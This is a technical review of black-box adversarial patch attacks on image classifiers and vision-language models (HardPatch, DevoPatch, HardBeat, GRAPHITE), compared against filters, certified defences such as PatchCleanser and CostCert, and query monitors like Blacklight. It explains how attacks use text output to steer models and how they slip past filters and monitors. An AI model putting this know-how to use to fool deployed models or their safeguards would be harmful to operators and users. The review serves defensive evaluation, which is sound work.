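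Those results are for patches made for one image at a time. In the universal version, HardPatch averages the importance of each region over all the test images, then optimises one set of noise for all of them. Ai and colleagues show the results only as graphs. They built the patches from the whole test set, so the results don't measure how well the patches work on unseen images. In a separate test on BLIP-2, they prepared attacks on one set of images and measured them on another. The similarity was 0.72 to 0.74, against about 0.84 without the change, which suggests that part of the effect carries over to new images.

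### Why a sentence is not a bare label

In the earlier banana example, a label-only attacker couldn't tell that patch A brought the model closer to "toaster" and patch B did not. A model that answers in sentences could easily reveal the difference. The answers and similarities below are invented.

| Picture sent | Label | Sentence | Similarity to "a toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | banana | a banana on a table | 0.45 |
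| With patch A | banana | a banana beside a metal box | 0.58 |
| With patch B | banana | a ripe banana on a table | 0.44 |

The attacker computes the similarities without extra queries and learns from them which patch to keep. HardPatch needs these similarities to rank the 49 regions. If a classifier returned only a label, blanking out one region would usually leave the label unchanged, so most regions would tie.

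Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, had already shown how much an attacker can learn from text. Their attack makes faint changes to the whole image. It first uses public models to push the image towards a target sentence, then improves it by querying the model under attack. If s is the similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence, they estimate the best direction as the average of

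[s(x' + σδ) − s(x')]·δ / σ

over 100 random changes δ, where σ sets the size of the change. HardPatch records only whether each change helped, while this formula also uses how much it helped. With eight steps, the queries come to about 800.

On the model Img2Prompt, the average similarity to the target sentence was 0.461 for unaltered images, 0.476 after the first stage and 0.791 after the queries, so almost all of the improvement came from comparing sentences. On LLaVA, the queries raised the average similarity from 0.400 to 0.542.

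HardPatch may be the first patch attack on large vision-language models to rely only on the model's text output, but it wasn't the first attack to do so. An earlier attack by Zhao and colleagues used the same feedback in its second stage, which they also tested without the first. Ai and colleagues class that attack as a transfer attack, because it starts from public models, and describe HardPatch as the first hard-label attack on these models.

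Text still gives an attacker less precise feedback than confidence scores. Many small changes to an image produce the same sentence, and if none of HardPatch's 200 changes helps, its formula for the next step divides zero by zero. Some models also generate text partly at random, so the same image can produce different answers, and an attacker may mistake a random change in wording for progress.

HardPatch is therefore "hard-label" only in the sense that the attacker sees no probabilities or gradients. It isn't a label-only attack like DevoPatch, where each query returns one label and nothing else. "Text-only" would be a better name, because the attacker sees the model's text, which reveals more than a bare label but less than a full set of scores. This difference in feedback means that the two attacks' query counts aren't directly comparable. It also means that an operator who hides a text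 model's probabilities still gives away more than one who hides a classifier's scores.

The setting would be truly label-only if the operator reduced each answer to a fixed choice, as a filter does when it uses a vision-language model internally but tells users only "allowed" or "blocked". HardPatch would then have almost nothing to compare. An attacker could still start from an allowed picture and shrink it over the blocked one, as DevoPatch does, because that search needs only a yes or no.

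## How patch defences and query monitoring fare

Defences against patches depend on different assumptions about the attacker. Filters are meant to remove a patch before the image reaches the classifier, which works only if the patch looks different from an ordinary photograph. Certified defences cover any patch contents, but only up to a maximum size and number of patches. Detectors depend on the attack leaving a trace, either in the attacked image or in the attacker's queries.

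### Filters that look for noise

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ in each small block of an image and fades the blocks where they differ most. Digital watermarking (DW) treats a patch like a visible watermark, finding an unusually dense cluster of pixels that influence the label and painting over it. Both defences suit gradient-based patches, which often look like dense, colourful noise.

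DevoPatch's patches have few of the features these filters detect. Each patch is a rectangle containing a piece of an ordinary photograph, with the usual smooth areas and edges. Only the border is artificial, and if the patch shows a toaster, smoothing the border leaves the toaster intact. The pixels that most influence the label cluster on the toaster, as they do in any normal picture of one. A filter strict enough to remove the patch would probably also remove the subject of many unaltered photographs.

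Chen and colleagues tested DevoPatch against both filters and against two certified defences, derandomized smoothing (DS) and ECViT, which is based on a vision transformer. The table also includes their results for undefended networks.

| Defence | Network | Unaltered images mislabelled | Area, untargeted | Area, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-152 | 0% | 10.00% | 23.78% |
| DW | ResNet-152 | 0.4% | 10.00% | 23.78% |
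| LGS | ResNet-152 | 3.1% | 9.87% | 23.63% |
| DS | ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 9.80% | 22.72% |
| None | ViT-B | not reported | 13.84% | 25.99% |
| ECViT | ECViT-B | 2.9% | 17.43% | 26.11% |

Every attack succeeded, as in DevoPatch's other tests, so the useful measure of a defence is how much it enlarges the patch. The filters did not enlarge it. With DW, the patch areas match the undefended ones to two decimal places and the average number of queries changed by at most three, probably because the filter changed very few labels.

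Chen and colleagues suggest that the patches get past the filters because they come from natural images. This is plausible but needs a control. They could put gradient-made patches of the same size in the same positions and check that the filters remove them.

The search may also help the attack get past a filter. DevoPatch queries the whole system, including the filter, so it keeps only rectangles that still produce the label the attacker wants after filtering. Even if a filter removed most pieces of photographs, the attacker could still use the rest.

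Classifiers can also be trained to ignore patches. Tao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on HardBeat's patches but leave the experiment to future work. This would probably work better against HardBeat's small squares than against DevoPatch's pieces of photographs, because a network trained to answer "banana" when a toaster is clearly visible might get worse at recognising toasters.

### How PatchCleanser proves its answers

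*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) recounts that by 2020 researchers had beaten both filters with attacks that used full knowledge of the model and the defence. Such failures led to certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's correct answer on a given test image. The proof covers attackers who have full access to the model, so it also covers those who see only labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

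PatchCleanser hides parts of the image behind blank masks and compares the classifier's answers. The defender chooses the masks so that at least one will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the patch is at most p pixels wide, and the defender wants k mask positions in each direction. The distance between neighbouring masks, s, and the width of each mask, m, are then

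s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image and six mask positions in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64. This gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels.

Now suppose that an attacker has put a toaster patch on a picture of a banana. PatchCleanser works as follows.

1. **First round.** Classify the image under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label. Here, the mask that hides the patch gives "banana", while most of the others give "toaster".
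2. **Second round.** Take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it in turn. If all the resulting labels match that mask's first label, return it. When the first mask hides the patch, adding a second should make no difference, so the algorithm returns "banana".
3. **Fallback.** If no label passes the second round, return the majority label from the first.

The proof requires the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs to check, including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier passes, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label at any of the three steps:

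- In the first round, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In the second round, one of the added masks hides the patch and gives the correct label, so a wrong label can't get unanimous support.
- If the correct label is in the minority after the first round, the mask that hides the patch gets unanimous support in the second, so the algorithm never reaches the fallback.

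The check requires the true label, so an operator can use it to measure what share of test images the proof covers, but not to certify a newly uploaded picture.

### What the guarantees cover

Xiang and colleagues report the following results for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer on ImageNet. Each row assumes one square patch that can be anywhere in the image.

| Largest patch, share of image | Certified accuracy |
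|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8.2% (64 by 64 pixels) | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 by 112 pixels) | 20.5% |

On unaltered images, PatchCleanser was almost as accurate as the undefended network, scoring about 84% when set up for patches of up to 3%, compared with 84.8%. Its main drawback was speed, since classifying an image with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds on average instead of 17. Using four masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified accuracy for 2% patches to 44.3%.

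Allowing for more kinds of patch also weakens the guarantee. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for square patches covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% for rectangles of any shape up to that area. It was 63.2% for one square covering 2%, but 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. These differences matter because DevoPatch chooses the shape of its rectangle, and GRAPHITE can use several separate pieces.

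DS uses voting instead of masks. The classifier labels many small parts of the image separately, and DS outputs the label with the most votes. If a patch can touch at most Δ of these parts, it can switch at most Δ votes from the correct label to another, which narrows the lead by at most 2Δ. The correct label therefore still wins if it leads by more than 2Δ votes.

A hypothetical example shows why large patches are a problem. Suppose a classifier votes on 224 vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide, with one starting at each column of the image and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 51 strips, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 102 votes. DevoPatch's average untargeted patch against DS has the area of a square about 70 pixels wide, which would touch 89 strips and raise the required lead to more than 178 votes. Its average targeted patch has the area of a square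 about 107 pixels wide, which would touch 126 strips and require a lead of more than 252 votes, but there are only 224.

### Broken guarantees and attacks outside their terms

An attacker could break a certified guarantee only by changing the label of a certified image with a patch within the stated limits, which would reveal a mistake in the proof or the code. No published result for DevoPatch, HardBeat or GRAPHITE shows such a case.

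Chen and colleagues note that ECViT can't certify images against rectangular patches larger than 10% of the image. Their untargeted patches on ECViT averaged 17.43%, so most were probably too large for the guarantee to cover. Some may have been smaller than 10%, but those would break the guarantee only if the images had been certified for that patch size, and the researchers don't report whether they were.

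ECViT is also the only one of the four defences that made the patches clearly larger. Untargeted patches were about a quarter larger against ECViT (17.43%) than against the undefended ViT-B (13.84%), while targeted patches were almost the same size. Chen and colleagues compare ECViT with DS (9.80%), but ViT-B is a better baseline because ECViT and DS use different kinds of network.

Tao and colleagues report that PatchCleanser's average certified accuracy against HardBeat was 0.17% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on SVHN. However, they ran the certification on images that already contained the patch, whereas the proof applies to clean images. Certification requires the correct label under every pair of masks, including pairs that leave the patch visible. An image with a working patch will therefore almost always fail, even if PatchCleanser would return the correct label.

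The masks probably also caused many of the failures. Almost no images passed, even though the averages cover all class pairs, including those where HardBeat's patches rarely worked. Tao and colleagues explain that a patch this large requires large masks, which can change the label of a clean image. With six positions in each direction, a 7-pixel patch requires masks of 11 by 11 pixels, and two of these can hide almost a quarter of a 32-by-32 image.

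Training on images with random areas blanked out can make a classifier much more tolerant of masks. When Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet this way, its certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image rose from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9% to 65.3% on SVHN. If Tao and colleagues used classifiers without this training, a result near zero on SVHN would be expected even without HardBeat.

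In their other, more informative test, they ran PatchCleanser on the patched images and found that it didn't improve the classifier's accuracy in most cases. This is a practical failure, but it doesn't contradict the proof. If the masks were large enough to hide the patch, the clean version of every image that PatchCleanser misclassified must have lacked a certificate.

An attack can fail even on an image without a certificate. When Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet images, it certified 63.6% of them but classified 69.9% correctly under the stronger of two gradient-based attacks. The same attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero.

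GRAPHITE tested its patches against PatchGuard, a defence that uses a network whose internal features each depend on a small region of the image. A small patch can therefore affect only a few features and must make them unusually strong to change the label. PatchGuard looks for such features and ignores them. On 50 randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, GRAPHITE's patches still worked in 72.5% of simulated views, although the views had smaller rotations than usual and no changes in lighting. Each attack took about 153,000 queries on average.

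GRAPHITE's patches covered an average of 16.5% of the image. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, PatchGuard's certificates on CIFAR-10 cover only one square patch, occupying 0.4% or 2.4% of the image. Either the patches' size alone or GRAPHITE's spread-out masks could explain their success against PatchGuard. Seventeen of the patches covered less than 10% of the image and worked about as well, in 70.9% of views, which weakens the case for size alone. Limiting GRAPHITE to a single square covering 2.4% of the image would test PatchGuard's guarantee.

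### Larger patches and longer lists of labels

More recent work certifies predictions against larger patches, but with a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that return a list of k labels, such as shopping apps that suggest products from a photograph. Its defence, CostCert, certifies that the correct label will stay somewhere on the list.

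Like DS, CostCert counts votes from parts of the image. In one example, "panda" has nine votes, and "cat" and "dog" have four each. A patch controls three of the votes for "panda", so six are safe. If the attacker gives all three to either rival, that rival beats "panda" by seven votes to six. PatchGuard's method compares "panda" with each rival separately, so it assumes both could win and guarantees only third place. CostCert counts the total votes the attacker needs. Bringing both rivals level with "panda" would take four votes, one more than the patch controls, so CostCert guarantees second place.

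Zhou and colleagues tested patches of up to 112 by 112 pixels. At 80 by 80 pixels, about 13% of the image, PatchGuard could give no useful guarantee for at least half of the ImageNet images. At 96 by 96 pixels, about 18% of the image, it certified none, while CostCert reached a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%. DevoPatch's average untargeted patch on ECViT covers slightly less area than that, but a certificate for a square patch doesn't cover a long, thin rectangle of the same area.

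The 57.3% is a best case, and longer lists are easier to certify. CostCert also adds up the effort needed to lift several rivals above the correct label. This doesn't help a classifier that returns only one label, because the attacker then has to lift only one rival. PatchCleanser remains more relevant to such a system, because it certifies the single label that users receive.

### Detecting the patch

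SentiNet looks for universal patches. It cuts out the part of an image that most influences the label and pastes it onto clean images. If their labels change to match the original image's label, the cut-out part is probably a patch.

Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet on HardBeat's CIFAR-10 patches that had attack success rates above 60%. SentiNet's detection accuracy averaged 50.53%, compared with the 98.5% its developers reported for Brown and colleagues' gradient-based patches. If half of the test images contained a patch, 50.53% is about what random guessing would achieve.

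Tao and colleagues explain that HardBeat's patches are less strongly linked to the target class. Each patch also needs to fool the classifier on only one source class, so it may not work when SentiNet pastes it onto images of other classes. Testing SentiNet with clean images from the source class would show whether this is the reason.

DevoPatch would pose a different problem for SentiNet, which might not be able to tell its patches from ordinary objects. A patch taken from a photograph of a toaster might change the labels of other images, but so might a toaster cut from an unaltered image. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

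### Detecting the search

An operator can also look for the queries that an attacker makes while searching for a patch. Blacklight does this by computing short codes from many segments of each incoming image and comparing them with the codes of earlier images. It flags the query if enough codes match.

Query monitoring should detect DevoPatch easily, because all its queries combine the same two pictures. Late in the search, the rectangle's edges often move by no more than one pixel. For a rectangle of 71 by 71 pixels, this changes at most 288 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.6%.

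Chen and colleagues argue that using fewer queries helps an attacker avoid monitors that look for long runs of similar images, but they did not test DevoPatch against any monitor. Needing 1,350 queries instead of 10,000 would help against a monitor that reacts only after several thousand similar images, but would make little difference if the monitor reacts to the first few.

A universal search needn't produce such similar queries, because it has to test each patch on many different photographs. Two queries can differ almost everywhere except in the patch. But HardBeat normally reuses the same set of photographs, and two queries with the same photograph differ only inside the patch, so at least 95% of their pixels match.

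In Tao and colleagues' test, Blacklight flagged far less than 1% of the queries, and only after the attack was mostly complete. HardBeat's patches still had an average success rate of 70%, close to the 74% in the earlier test on Clarifai. But the researchers had adapted the attack to this monitor, so the result doesn't show how well Blacklight would detect HardBeat in its usual form. The test also covered only ten class pairs, with 240 queries each.

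Monitoring has to catch the attacker during the search, because once the attacker has a universal patch, each new image needs only one query, and that query doesn't resemble earlier ones. A strict monitor could also flag honest customers who upload several photographs of the same scene or frames from a video. The detection rates for HardBeat don't show how often this would happen, so an operator would need to measure false alarms on normal traffic before blocking anyone.
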